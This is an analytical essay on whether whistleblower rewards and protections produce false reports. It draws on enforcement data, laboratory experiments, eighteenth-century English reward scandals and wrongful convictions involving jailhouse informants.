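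Medicare spending is a more concrete measure, because the government can see what it pays for. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined dozens of successful qui tam suits, in four groups, against hundreds of defendants. For each group, he tracked Medicare's spending on the type of care the whistleblowers called fraudulent. He estimated what that spending would have been without the suits by combining spending on similar types of care that no suit had involved, shifted in time so that its earlier growth matched that of the spending in question.

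Spending fell far below this estimate. After subtracting what doctors spent on substitute treatments, Leder-Luis puts the savings at $18.9 billion in the first five years, about ten times the $1.9 billion the defendants paid in settlements. All whistleblower suits cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018, not counting what defendants spent on lawyers.

The four groups come from the largest successful cases, so they are a poor guide to typical suits and no guide to failed ones. Some of the drop in spending could also have come from honest doctors giving up a legitimate treatment for fear of being sued. Leder-Luis looked for harm to patients in one of the four groups, which involved a procedure for spinal fractures, and found none. He says that he measures the benefits of these suits and does not compare the Act with having no reward law.

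*A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviews further studies that point the same way. One found that a reward programme in Israel deterred tax evasion. Another, by Raleigh, found that insiders at companies that had lobbied against the SEC's programme made less money from buying their company's shares once the programme was in force.

This research is good evidence that rewards reduce fraud, but only indirect evidence about the accuracy of reports. If wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, as Rizzolli and Stanca found, strong deterrence suggests that false reports do not often lead to penalties. But we can infer almost nothing from deterrence about the share of tips that are true, because companies would still have good reason to avoid fraud if the SEC received 99 false tips for every true one and reliably found the true one.

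### Cases with and without a whistleblower

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2017) compared enforcement cases against companies that had misstated their finances, some with a whistleblower and some without. The cases with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties for the companies and longer prison sentences for the executives responsible. Call and colleagues conclude that whistleblowers are a valuable source of information for regulators.

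Whistleblowers may have given investigators better evidence in these cases. They may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. Because the comparison covers only cases that the authorities chose to bring, it leaves out nearly everyone who made a false report about an innocent company. The comparison supports the view that insiders' information is useful when true, which few critics of rewards dispute.

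Deterrence does not always require a reward. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite Wilde, who found that companies reduced misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance for at least two years after a whistleblower accused them. Wilde did not examine rewards.

### The British regulators' case against rewards

The note that the FCA and PRA sent to Parliament in 2014 remains the best-known official case against rewards. Grodecki writes in *Whistleblower Rewards May Soon Materialize In UK* that the government and other agencies relied on its conclusions when they too rejected rewards.

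The note's most useful evidence is from Britain, where the whistleblowing cases recorded by the FCA rose 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013. The FCA expected a further rise of about 30% in 2014, to around 1,200, which would nearly triple the number in three years without any rewards. This is a good reason not to credit rewards with every increase in American tips. The regulators also objected that the American programmes needed complex and costly administration, generated large legal fees and paid only a tiny minority of whistleblowers, most of whom would rather have better protection.

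The FCA and PRA concluded from the lack of early American evidence that rewards "will not encourage whistleblowing". That prediction went further than the evidence allowed and is hard to reconcile with their warning about opportunists.

The note was seven pages long and cited no research. In *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, Nyreröd recalls that it made his then boss "furious". This was the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo, who co-wrote the model of court errors described earlier. Spagnolo set him to work on a response, which appeared years later. *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) argues that much of what even important institutions had written about rewards had no empirical support or contradicted the available evidence.

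When the National Whistleblower Center sent its rebuttal in 2018, the PRA's chief executive replied that opinions about rewards reflected local legal, political and social norms (Woods, 2018). He added that fines and recoveries were the wrong measure of the PRA's own rules, which aimed to let people speak up without fear of retaliation. That is a reasonable defence of protections, but he did not address whether rewards make reports less accurate, and the regulators offered no better data.

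On costs, Nyreröd and Spagnolo have the stronger argument. They estimate, very roughly, that the average tip to the SEC brings in about $60,000 in sanctions and costs about $2,300 to process. For the IRS, the figures are about $31,000 and $590. Critics point out that cases linked to whistleblowers produced only about 5% of the money the SEC recovered between 2012 and 2016. Nyreröd and Spagnolo reply that the whistleblower office had under 1% of the agency's staff and that many tips from those years had not yet led to a case. Their point about timing is fair, but the staffing comparison is too generous to the programme because other SEC employees do most of the investigating.

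These averages do not measure accuracy, because one tip worth $60 million and 999 worthless ones would also average $60,000. Nyreröd and Spagnolo, citing the National Whistleblower Center, say there is little to no evidence that fabrication is common. Neither this nor Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's counts show that fabrication is rare.

The complaint that rewards go to a tiny minority is partly right. Dey and colleagues put the average relator's expected reward at about $140,000, but they appear to have multiplied twice by the chance of settling. The suits in their sample produced $18.3 billion in settlements, or about $3.6 million per suit including those that failed, and a typical 20% share of that is roughly $700,000. Most relators still receive nothing. Judging by the neighbourhoods whistleblowers live in afterwards, Dey and colleagues estimate that their incomes fall by about $6,500 a year,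 so a relator who loses may never recover the lost income.

A regulator could respond by paying smaller rewards to more people, as several countries do. Nyreröd and Spagnolo think this would make the average report worse. Senior employees with the best evidence usually have the most to lose, so a small reward would not persuade them, but it might persuade someone with little information and little at stake. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, a $500,000 reward attracted the fabricator but not the honest insider.

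Nyreröd and Spagnolo's main example is South Korea, which pays people who report illegal agreements between competitors. Its competition authority offered up to about $19,000 in 2002 and raised the limit to $94,000 the next year because too few people had come forward. It then raised the limit to about $1 million in 2005 and $2.8 million in 2012. The authority evidently believed that larger rewards would bring in more or better information, but Nyreröd and Spagnolo give no figures for the accuracy of reports at each reward level.

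## What laboratory experiments show about protection, payment and lying

Researchers who study real whistleblower programmes rarely know which reports were false. In a laboratory they can know, because they watch one player in a game break or keep a rule, then see whether another player reports a violation. They can count both unreported violations and reports of violations that never happened.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, used this method with 600 students at the University of Hamburg. They offered no rewards and studied protection from dismissal, which can by itself give people a reason to lie.

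### How the game worked

The students played 30 rounds, each time in a new group of four made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. The employer could break a rule, which earned her 50 points and cost the bystander up to 70. The employee saw what she did and chose whether to file a report asking the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report. If he investigated, he always learned the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. The employer then decided whether to dismiss the employee, who earned 40 points if she kept him and nothing if she dismissed him.

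Half of the employees were strong and each produced 80 points for the employer, while the other half were weak and each produced 30. A replacement would produce 70, so an employer who cared only about points would keep a strong employee and dismiss a weak one. Without protection, a weak employee could do nothing to save his job. If the rules protected anyone who filed a report, he could save it by accusing his employer, even if she had done nothing wrong.

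Employees stated in advance what they would do if the employer broke the rule and what they would do if she kept it. The researchers could therefore measure how often employees would accuse an innocent employer using every round, even those in which the employer had broken the rule.

The four main versions of the game differed in when an employee who reported was protected. One offered no protection. Another protected anyone who made a report, a simplified form of a belief standard. A third protected the employee only if the prosecutor also opened an investigation, and the strictest only if the investigation confirmed the violation, as a fact standard does.

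| | No protection | Any report protects (belief standard) | Report protects if investigated | Report protects if confirmed (fact standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak employees reporting a real violation | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Strong employees reporting a real violation | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Weak employees accusing an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| Strong employees accusing an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
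| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Employers of weak employees who broke the rule | 38% | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Employers of strong employees who broke the rule | 42% | 56% | 56% | 46% |

### More true reports, more lies and fewer investigations

Protection encouraged true reports. Strong employees had good reason to want it, because without it employers dismissed 30% of those who reported them and only 1% of those who kept quiet, even though dismissing a strong employee lost the employer 10 points.

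Under the belief standard, false reports rose more than true ones, so the share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%. All the false reports were lies, because the employee always knew what the employer had done.

This fall changed whether the prosecutor could expect to gain by investigating. Compared with ignoring a report, investigating earned him 10 points if the employer was guilty and lost him 20 if she was innocent, so it was worthwhile for a prosecutor who cared only about his own points only when more than two thirds of reports were true. Reports were just reliable enough without protection, but not under the belief standard. The investigation rate fell from 93% to 65%, though many prosecutors still investigated, especially those who had shared money generously in a separate test.

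The extra reports did not expose a larger share of violations. The figures above, together with the investigations that prosecutors opened without a report, suggest that prosecutors caught about 71% of violations when there was no protection and about 61% under the belief standard. They investigated nearly half of innocent employers under the belief standard, up from about a third without protection.

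Mechtenberg and colleagues predicted that protection would make employers of strong employees break the rule less often. These employers broke it more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that protection failed to deter violations than that it encouraged them.

The averages may also understate the problem, because the students were still learning how to use the rules, and how far to trust each other, when the game ended. The share of weak employees willing to accuse an innocent employer rose from 77% in the first ten rounds to 90% in the last ten, while the share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 73% to 57%.

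Investigations never wrongly found an employer guilty, so no innocent employer paid a fine. False reports were harmful because they made prosecutors less willing to act on true ones.

### Why employees with safe jobs also lied

The researchers expected weak employees to lie under the belief standard, but not strong ones, who had little to fear if they kept quiet. Of the 44 students who played a strong employee with an innocent employer in that version, 16 never made a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more risk-averse than the 16. They may have treated a false report as free insurance against a dismissal that almost never happened.

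Concern for the employer did little to deter false reports. In another version of the game, every investigation took 10 points from the employer, as bad publicity might, and employees were again protected only if there was an investigation. The rates of false reporting were 72% for weak employees and 31% for strong ones, about the same as when the employer lost no points.

Some students made false reports even when there was no protection to gain. Confusion or mischief could explain this, as could weak employees' resentment of a dismissal they could not avoid. Only the increase in false reports above this level is evidence that protection leads people to lie.

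### Belief standard or fact standard?

The fact standard prevented most false reports. They fell to 19% among weak employees and 5% among strong ones, while true reports stayed well above their level without protection. Requiring only that the prosecutor open an investigation prevented far fewer false reports, because a false report could still trigger an investigation.

The original working paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (March 2017), argued for fact standards, concluding that they led to better reporting and deterrence. A revised version from May 2017 criticised the G20 group of large economies for recommending easy access to protection. It also reported how often prosecutors made the wrong decision, either ignoring a guilty employer or investigating an innocent one. They did so 41% of the time under the belief standard, 31% without protection and 23% under the fact standard.

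The March 2018 version kept the main experimental figures but was more cautious about policy. It described the fact standard as a benchmark that was "not meant as a policy recommendation", because real whistleblowers may wait years for a court to confirm a violation and investigators can miss one. The journal version, *Whistleblower protection* (2020), reports in its abstract that protection increased reporting but did not improve detection or deterrence, mainly because prosecutors investigated less. That finding about prosecutors appears in every version. The abstract no longer offers the earlier policy advice and states no preference for either standard.

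The caution was justified, partly because the experiment's belief standard is looser than most real ones. In the experiment, a student kept his protection even after his lie was exposed. Laws that protect reasonable belief, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's whistleblower directive, do not cover someone who knows his report is false. An employer may still struggle to prove what he knew, so some liars would keep their protection in practice, but probably not all.

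The experiment also leaves out honest mistakes, which are the main reason to have a belief standard. Every student knew for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, but real employees are often unsure, and a fact standard leaves them unprotected if they report a violation and turn out to be wrong.

The honest insider from the earlier example risks losing $400,000 by reporting. Suppose protection would save her all of it, and the authorities can confirm 80% of the real violations that people report. Under a fact standard, if she is certain of her facts, she has a 20% chance of going unprotected and an expected loss of $80,000. If she is only 60% sure, the chance rises to 52% and the expected loss to $208,000. A belief standard that worked perfectly would reduce both losses to zero, provided her belief was reasonable.

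The engineer who could not open the folder of test results is in the second position. Under a fact standard, she might reasonably keep quiet, even though a regulator with the power to demand the folder could quickly settle the question.

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested part of this problem by making investigations under the fact standard miss 30% of violations. True reports fell from 92% to 86% among weak employees and from 80% to 76% among strong ones, though these drops could be due to chance. The share of employers who broke the rule rose from 20% to 32% among those with weak employees and from 46% to 65% among those with strong ones. The employees still knew they were right, so this version shows the effect of investigations that miss violations, not of an employee's own doubts.

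Whistleblowers who report accurately may still not be protected in time. A German geriatric nurse named Heinisch correctly reported her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

### What happens if every report is investigated

In another Hamburg experiment, protection increased false reports but also deterred wrongdoing. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, had 147 students play a similar game without a prosecutor. A manager could embezzle money, and an employee could report her. Every report automatically led to an investigation that revealed the truth. The manager then chose whether to send the employee some of her own money or take up to 30 points from him. Any money she sent tripled in value, and he decided how much to return.

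The researchers tested two protections. Immunity stopped the manager from taking points from an employee who had reported. Anonymity hid the report from the manager until after she had made her choice.

| | Neither | Anonymity | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees reporting real embezzlement | 72% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Employees accusing an innocent manager | 13% | 22% | 31% | 54% |
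| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 32% | 24% | 8% |
| Managers who trusted the employee with money | 30% | 34% | 26% | 17% |

With both protections, more than half of employees were willing to accuse an innocent manager, yet embezzlement almost disappeared. Managers knew that an employee would probably report them and that an investigation would follow, whereas employers in Mechtenberg's experiment could hope that the prosecutor would ignore the report. This suggests that false reports weaken deterrence mainly when there are so many that investigators look into fewer reports, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

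The share of reports that were true fell from roughly three quarters with neither protection to about one in seven with both. Part of this fall occurred because managers stopped embezzling, which left employees with little to report truthfully. An authority that judged its programme by this share alone could therefore abandon a law that was deterring wrongdoing.

Managers lost 10 points for each investigation, and they trusted employees less when both kinds of protection were in place. Wallmeier and Promann suggest that managers tended to trust employees who had kept quiet about embezzlement, and that employees could no longer show this loyalty once embezzlement stopped. Losing that kind of trust might not be bad for a company.

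The same students always played eight rounds without immunity and then eight with it, so experience may explain some of the change attributed to immunity. Anonymity alone had no statistically significant effect on reporting or embezzlement, and only 19 managers took part in the anonymous sessions.

### Does payment displace moral motives?

Wallmeier and Promann also review experiments on financial incentives. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that rewards made people more willing to report, and found no evidence that rewards substantially displaced other motives. Schmolke and Utikal found that rewards, fines for staying silent and simple instructions to report all increased reporting.

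In Fiorin's study of the Afghan education ministry, by contrast, payment reduced reporting when a report would have consequences for the absent colleague. The study was a field experiment with 2,040 employees, which gives it an advantage over a game between strangers. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that payment discourages reporting when people already feel uneasy about harming the person they report.

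These findings concern whether people will report something that really happened. No workplace experiment appears to have offered a whistleblower reward and counted how many people invented a violation to collect it. The closest experiments are modelled on jailhouse informants, who can gain from testifying against someone else.

The protection experiments offer indirect evidence about rewards. In Mechtenberg's game, protection was worth 40 points to a weak employee, much like a payment. Weak employees usually lied under the belief standard, which gave them protection for any report. Under the fact standard, which protected them only if an investigation confirmed the violation, they lied no more often than when they had nothing to gain. A whistleblower reward resembles the fact standard because the authorities pay only after a successful action. This suggests that a reward could attract fewer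 lies than generous protection does, at least if false reports hardly ever succeed. The game did not test what happens when false reports sometimes succeed, because its investigators never convicted an innocent employer.

A useful next experiment would pay a reward for each conviction and raise the share of innocent employers who are convicted in steps, starting from a small share. This could directly test the models of Givati and of Buccirossi and colleagues.

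### Waiting for a fraud to grow

A reward can also affect when people report. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017) gave participants, including auditors and accountants, a story about someone who discovers a superior's fraud, and asked how likely this person was to use a whistleblower hotline. Florida Atlantic University describes their work in *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud*.

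Participants thought a person was less likely to report fraud promptly when a reward was available but the fraud was too small to qualify than when there was no reward. They also thought the person was more likely to wait for the fraud to grow. The researchers' explanation is that mentioning money makes people weigh costs and benefits instead of right and wrong, which gives them less reason to report a fraud too small to earn a reward.

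The IRS has a threshold of $2 million, twice the SEC's, so the problem matters in practice. Someone who waits until a fraud is large enough to qualify may still report it accurately, but by then the victims will have lost more and evidence may have disappeared. The experiment did not test whether penalties for delay, such as the SEC's, would prevent such waiting. It also asked participants to predict what someone else would do, which is weaker evidence than observing their own choices.

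### Do rewards discourage internal reports?

An employee who first raises a concern inside the company may learn that she is mistaken. If rewards led people to skip this step, the number of honestly mistaken reports could rise even if no one was tempted to lie.

Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, argues that this fear is unjustified because people who want to prevent harm tend to report it internally as well as externally. His survey asked respondents to imagine being an assistant quality manager at a car company who discovers that new cars are leaving the factory without a device that reduces harmful emissions. A person who cares about the pollution has good reason to tell a supervisor immediately, even at the risk of losing a reward, because every day of delay puts more of these cars on the road.

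His earlier paper, *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018), allows for an exception, presenting a model in which larger rewards can either increase or reduce internal reporting. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, his summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that the threat of an external report can push a company to act on internal ones, but an excessive reward can overshadow people's other reasons for reporting internally.

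Leeb (2025) overstates the result in *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated* by writing that the survey "statistically disproves" the criticism. Leeb was an intern at the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. Answers about an imaginary car factory cannot establish what employees would do with millions of dollars at stake. The answers are consistent with the False Claims Act data, in which Dey and colleagues found no fall in internal reporting after rewards rose. Together, these findings make a large effect on internal reporting less likely, though neither rules one out for unusually large rewards.

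### From students to professionals

The stakes in these games were tiny. In Mechtenberg's experiment, a weak employee who saved his job with a lie gained 40 points, worth about €2.67 if that round was paid. The researchers drew only three of the 30 rounds for payment, so the lie was worth about 27 cents on average. Wallmeier and Promann note that people who are dishonest in laboratories tend to be dishonest outside them, but this is better evidence about who will lie than about how many people will.

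Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. A professional facing dismissal has far more to gain from a false report than a student in an experiment does, but he also risks prosecution, legal bills and a ruined reputation. He usually has to give details that someone can check, while the students only had to choose whether to ask for an investigation.

The games also made unusual situations common. In Mechtenberg's experiment, half of the employees were at risk of dismissal for poor performance. If only 5% had been, and behavior had otherwise stayed the same, about 40% of employees with innocent employers would still have made false reports under the belief standard, because so many strong employees did. If the strong employees had told the truth, as the model predicted, the figure would have been about 4%. The rate of false reports in a real company therefore depends heavily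 on whether people with secure jobs would lie for a little extra security. The strong employees' lying seems the least likely result to carry over to a real workplace, where a false accusation would put a secure job at risk.

It is more plausible that people who already expect to be dismissed would lie. To support this concern, Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a practitioner who complained in 2004 that employees with marginal performance were raising issues to gain protection. But the practitioner also said the company had found "some merit" in those issues. In the experiment, protection made weak employees more likely to report both real and imaginary violations, so an investigator who ignored everyone with a poor performance review would miss many true reports.

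## Reward systems that produced false accusations

Investigators in the Hamburg experiments never found an innocent person guilty, but real courts have imprisoned and even hanged innocent people on the testimony of witnesses whom the state had rewarded. The best-documented cases come from eighteenth-century England, which paid cash to people who helped convict robbers, and from the United States, where prosecutors offer leniency to prisoners who testify against others.

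### England's rewards for convicting robbers

In the late seventeenth century, England relied on victims to catch and prosecute criminals, and many victims did not bother. In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught and successfully prosecuted a highway robber. It later made the same offer for burglars, and for most of the years from 1720 to 1752 the Crown added another £100 for street robberies in and around London. An artisan family spent about £40 a year, according to Clayton and Shoemaker's *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (2022), so £140 would have covered three and a half years of its spending, though seven people typically shared a reward.

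As with an SEC award, nobody collected the reward unless the case succeeded. But the Treasury made no inquiries of its own before paying. When a jury at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, convicted a defendant on the full charge of highway robbery, burglary or housebreaking, the Treasury paid the £40 about 95% of the time. It told judges to divide the money in public, but judges often just signed a list that the claimants had agreed among themselves.

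That left the trial as the only real check. Until the 1730s, a person accused of a serious crime could not have a lawyer question the witnesses. He had to cross-examine them himself, as Lemmings (2005) explains in *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England*. A conviction for highway robbery carried an automatic death sentence.

The people with the most to gain were thief-takers, who made a business of catching criminals and recovering stolen goods. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, had as many as 150 thieves prosecuted between 1714 and 1724, and staged some of the crimes himself. The authorities hanged him in 1725.

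Stephen McDaniel's gang also staged crimes, with its own members as victims and witnesses. In early 1754 Mary Jones, who worked with the gang, accused a porter named Joshua Kidden of robbing her. McDaniel, John Berry and others gave evidence against him, according to a pamphlet published the next year, *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*. Kidden insisted he was innocent, and the prison chaplain believed him, but the authorities hanged him that February. The £100 offer had lapsed by then, so the gang probably had only £40 to share.

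That August the gang prosecuted two more men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, in Kent. Joseph Cox, a local high constable, discovered the plot and arrested McDaniel and three others. A jury convicted all four of conspiring to bring a false prosecution for the reward. In 1756 another jury convicted McDaniel, Berry and Jones of murdering Kidden, and the court sentenced them to death.

The authorities never carried out those sentences. London Lives, an online history of the city's poor, gives two possible reasons. Lawyers doubted that perjury could count as murder, and officials may have feared what the thief-takers would reveal about them. The historian Ruth Paley argues that officials had tolerated thief-takers for so long because exposing them would have exposed corruption throughout London's criminal courts.

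### How common were the frauds?

Paley thinks this corruption was endemic, but Clayton and Shoemaker find little evidence that it was widespread outside the main scandals. They identified 485 people who received rewards in London between 1728 and 1733, and 91.5% of them appeared in the surviving records for only one court session. Most of those whose role is known were victims or ordinary witnesses.

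These figures show that professionals did not dominate the system in those years, but someone who collected only one reward could still have lied. A conviction won by successful fraud would also look like any other in the records. By 1749 to 1751, thief-takers and the Bow Street Runners, an early detective force, were involved in almost half of London's rewards. Neither view lets us reliably estimate how many innocent people the courts convicted.

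There is better statistical evidence that rewards encouraged exaggeration. Juries often convicted a thief of a lesser offence to spare his life, in which case nobody received a reward. Witnesses therefore had a reason to make the crime sound more serious, much as an SEC informant might overstate a fraud just below the $1 million threshold. Between 1720 and 1751, juries found 52.8% of defendants charged with highway robbery guilty of the full offence, compared with 32.6% for all offences.

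Total convictions, including those for lesser offences, were not unusually high for the crimes that carried rewards. This suggests that the money affected how serious the crime appeared more than whether the jury convicted. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences between robberies and other thefts. But in one trial in the 1780s, the judge complained that an officer had "strained the evidence" by swearing that the prisoner had tried to escape, a claim that other witnesses disproved.

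The £100 reward also brought more cases to court. The Old Bailey tried over two-thirds more defendants for highway robbery when it was on offer than when it had lapsed. The Crown tended to offer the reward when people feared a crime wave, so it may not explain the whole increase. The court records also cannot show how many of the extra accusations were true.

### How the courts responded

In the 1730s judges began to let defence lawyers question witnesses, abandoning a centuries-old rule against this, according to Langbein's *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century* (1999). Lemmings, reviewing Langbein's later book, writes that the change came soon after scandals in which thief-takers and dishonest solicitors had invented evidence and coached witnesses to win rewards. Langbein infers that the judges wanted to restore the balance between prosecution and defence.

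Cross-examination could help defendants. In October 1754, Elizabeth Woodcock stood trial for stealing a few shillings from a drunken man in an alehouse. Her lawyer's questions undermined the man's evidence, and the judge stopped the case before she had to offer a defence. But the use of lawyers spread slowly, and in 1800 two-thirds of Old Bailey trials still had none.

Lawyers also used the rewards to attack witnesses who may have been honest. William Garrow, a leading defence lawyer, asked a thief-taker in 1785, "What is the price of the blood of these men, if they are convicted?" The jury acquitted his clients. Critics of Britain's current plan to pay whistleblowers in serious fraud cases fear that juries will react the same way.

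Parliament abolished the £40 rewards in 1818, partly because of concerns that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict.

### Jailhouse informants

A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who gives the authorities information about a crime, often by claiming that someone confessed to him. He may hope for a shorter sentence, dropped charges or money in return.

*Sometimes the Snitch Recants* (Heath, Stein and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that involved both money and favours. After the murder of a Montana saloon worker in 1994, a prisoner who wanted a cash reward told investigators that his son-in-law, Freddie Joe Lawrence, had admitted to the crime and named Paul Jenkins as his partner. Lawrence, who was in jail for a traffic violation, denied taking part but implicated Jenkins, and asked for a transfer to another jail. After the transfer, he withdrew his statement. A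 jury convicted both men without physical evidence against them. They spent 24 years in prison before tests matched DNA from the scene to someone else.

Several researchers have counted how often informants appear in cases where courts later cleared the defendant. Heath and colleagues made their own count and reported earlier counts by Garrett and Warden. Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Research Elevates Concerns over Snitch Testimony* (2015) gives figures from the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database.

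| Count | Cases | Informants included | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath and colleagues | 375 people cleared by DNA | Jailhouse only | 15% |
| Garrett | 250 people cleared by DNA | Jailhouse, alleged accomplices and others | 21% |
| National Registry, 2015 | 1,567 exonerations of all kinds | Jailhouse only | 8% |
| National Registry, 2015 | Murder exonerations | Jailhouse only | 15% |
| National Registry, 2015 | Death-penalty exonerations | Jailhouse only | 23% |
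| Warden | 111 wrongful convictions with a death sentence | All kinds, mostly jailhouse | 45% |

Much of the variation comes from which cases and informants each researcher included. The Innocence Project, the campaign group behind many DNA exonerations, puts the figure at nearly one in five in *Informing injustice*.

None of these figures is the share of informants who lie, because they leave out every case in which an informant helped to convict a guilty person. To find out whether convictions that involve informants are unusually likely to be wrong, we would also need to know how often informants testify in general:

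risk of error with an informant ÷ average risk of error = share of wrongful convictions with an informant ÷ share of all convictions with an informant

If informants testified in 3% of all comparable convictions, their presence in 15% of wrongful ones would mean that a conviction involving an informant was five times as likely as average to be wrong. If they testified in 15% of all comparable convictions, the risk would be no higher than average. Even a fivefold risk would not prove that informants caused the errors, because prosecutors may turn to them when other evidence is weak. Exonerations are also an unusual sample of wrongful convictions, because DNA can clear someone only if the criminal left some behind and the authorities kept it.

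An informant who reports a detailed confession from an innocent person has almost certainly made it up or repeated something another person made up. Heath and colleagues studied 55 cases with a jailhouse informant, and in seven of them no other type of evidence contributed to the conviction. Those seven men spent a total of 121 years in prison. Signs of a deal appeared in 51% of the 55 cases, and an informant later withdrew his account in 24%.

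### An experiment on false reports of a confession

Swanner, Beike and Cole tested the effect of incentives by letting participants report that another person had confessed to causing a computer crash, which stood in for a crime. The researchers expected an incentive to produce more true reports, but it increased only false ones, according to the University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information*. Beike said the incentive attracted opportunistic informants rather than reluctant ones.

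This experiment is some of the most direct evidence that an incentive can itself lead people to lie. But blaming someone for a computer crash is much less serious than accusing him of murder, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many real prisoners would lie. It also differs from a whistleblower programme in which an agency investigates a report before paying for it.

Robertson and Winkelman, in *Incentives, Lies, and Disclosure*, argue that inducements make testimony less useful as evidence even when prosecutors act in good faith. For example, if 30% of prisoners who heard a confession would testify without a deal, and 1% of those who heard nothing would invent one, then prisoners who heard a confession are 30 times as likely to testify to one. If a deal raises these figures to 60% and 20%, twice as many truthful witnesses testify, but they are only three times as likely to do so as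 prisoners who heard nothing, so each account is much weaker evidence.

### Why false confessions are hard to expose

A lie about a private conversation is hard to check, and informants can find enough facts to make it convincing. Leslie Vernon White, a convicted criminal and frequent informant, called government agencies posing as a law enforcement official to learn about defendants' cases. He demonstrated his method on American television in 1988. Heath and colleagues also cite accounts of police officers giving informants details, sometimes deliberately.

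The law requires prosecutors to tell the defence about any deal, but many informants expect a favour later without receiving an explicit promise. In a set of trials that ended in wrongful convictions, only 12.5% of informants admitted receiving an incentive. In 2000 an Oklahoma appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose an informant's criminal record, promised benefits, previous testimony and any withdrawn statements, according to ProPublica's *30 Years of Jailhouse Snitch Scandals*.

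Telling jurors about an informant's incentive may not be enough to protect a defendant from false testimony. Experiments with mock jurors have had mixed results on whether knowing about an incentive makes people less likely to convict. In one experiment, the defence gained nothing by pointing out the informant's motive but won more acquittals by exposing inconsistencies in his story. Defendants may therefore benefit more from facts the jury can test than from a warning that the witness is being rewarded.

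Other evidence may not be an independent check on an informant's claim either. In one experiment, people who heard that an informant had implicated someone changed their choice in an identity parade. In another, participants were more likely to see a match between two handwriting samples after reading an account from an informant who seemed reliable. A jury could then believe it had two separate pieces of evidence when one had influenced the other.

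### Small payments for petty offences

Rewards can also produce large numbers of reports that are true but hardly worth making. In eighteenth-century London, constables could collect 5 shillings for arresting a vagrant, or 10 if a magistrate agreed. Between July 1756 and July 1757, magistrates in Middlesex and Westminster approved £246 for the arrest of 498 people, according to London Lives. That is almost 10 shillings per person, so the magistrates seem to have allowed the higher sum nearly every time.

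One constable's reward claims in the summer of 1757 included an elderly couple with four children and a soldier's pregnant wife whom the army had not allowed to travel with her husband. These people may well have been vagrants under the law, because the definition included begging and sleeping in barns or the open air. If so, the constable's reports were true, and more careful fact-finding would not have prevented the harm, which came from a law that paid him to round up the poor.

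False accusations were possible too, because hearings were quick and the accused had little chance to find witnesses. But the number of arrests is not a measure of how common false accusations were, since true accusations could also lead to arrests.

Reward-seekers can also make a law unpopular without lying. London Lives reports that the Gin Act of 1736, which restricted the sale of spirits, was almost completely ineffective because the public resisted informers.

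### Four features of a reward system

The table compares these systems with the two main American whistleblower schemes.

| | Robbery rewards | Vagrancy rewards | Jailhouse informants | SEC tips | False Claims Act suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the informant's word alone win? | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Can the accused contest it? | Barely at first, better after the 1730s | Barely | Yes, but with little to check | Yes, with records and lawyers | Yes, with records and lawyers |
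| Does the payer check independently? | No | A magistrate holds a brief hearing | Often not, and the prosecutor wants the testimony | Yes | Yes, but the relator can continue alone |
| Is lying punished? | Seldom | Unclear | Perjury is a crime, but enforcement is unclear | It is a crime, but there is no published count of prosecutions | Fee awards are rare |

The last row probably does little to explain why some systems convicted innocent people. All of the systems could in theory punish at least some liars, but there is no good evidence that any did so reliably. McDaniel risked severe punishment and brought false cases anyway, presumably because he did not expect to get caught.

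The other three features distinguish the systems more clearly. Lockhart observes in *The Inside Track* (2024) that modern reward programmes treat whistleblowers primarily as sources of intelligence. SEC staff use a tip mainly to find other evidence, whereas a jailhouse informant's account is often the evidence itself.

A comparison within the English system also suggests that scrutiny matters more than the size of the reward. Between 1730 and 1732, when a London robbery conviction could earn £140, John Waller repeatedly accused innocent people. He worked alone, and many judges and jurors distrusted him. Juries acquitted several of his victims, and judges' doubts saved all but one of those sentenced to death. McDaniel's gang, which had several witnesses to support each story and seems to have avoided the Old Bailey, got Kidden hanged for a smaller reward. Two cases cannot prove the point,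 but we would expect the opposite result if money alone decided the outcome.

How easily a report can be checked also depends on the type of wrongdoing, which a legislature cannot change by redesigning the reward. A billing fraud leaves invoices and payments, while a street robbery or a conversation in a cell may leave no record. SEC staff might also struggle to check a report if the informant described only what an executive had said in private. Some of the SEC's apparent advantage therefore comes from the cases it handles.

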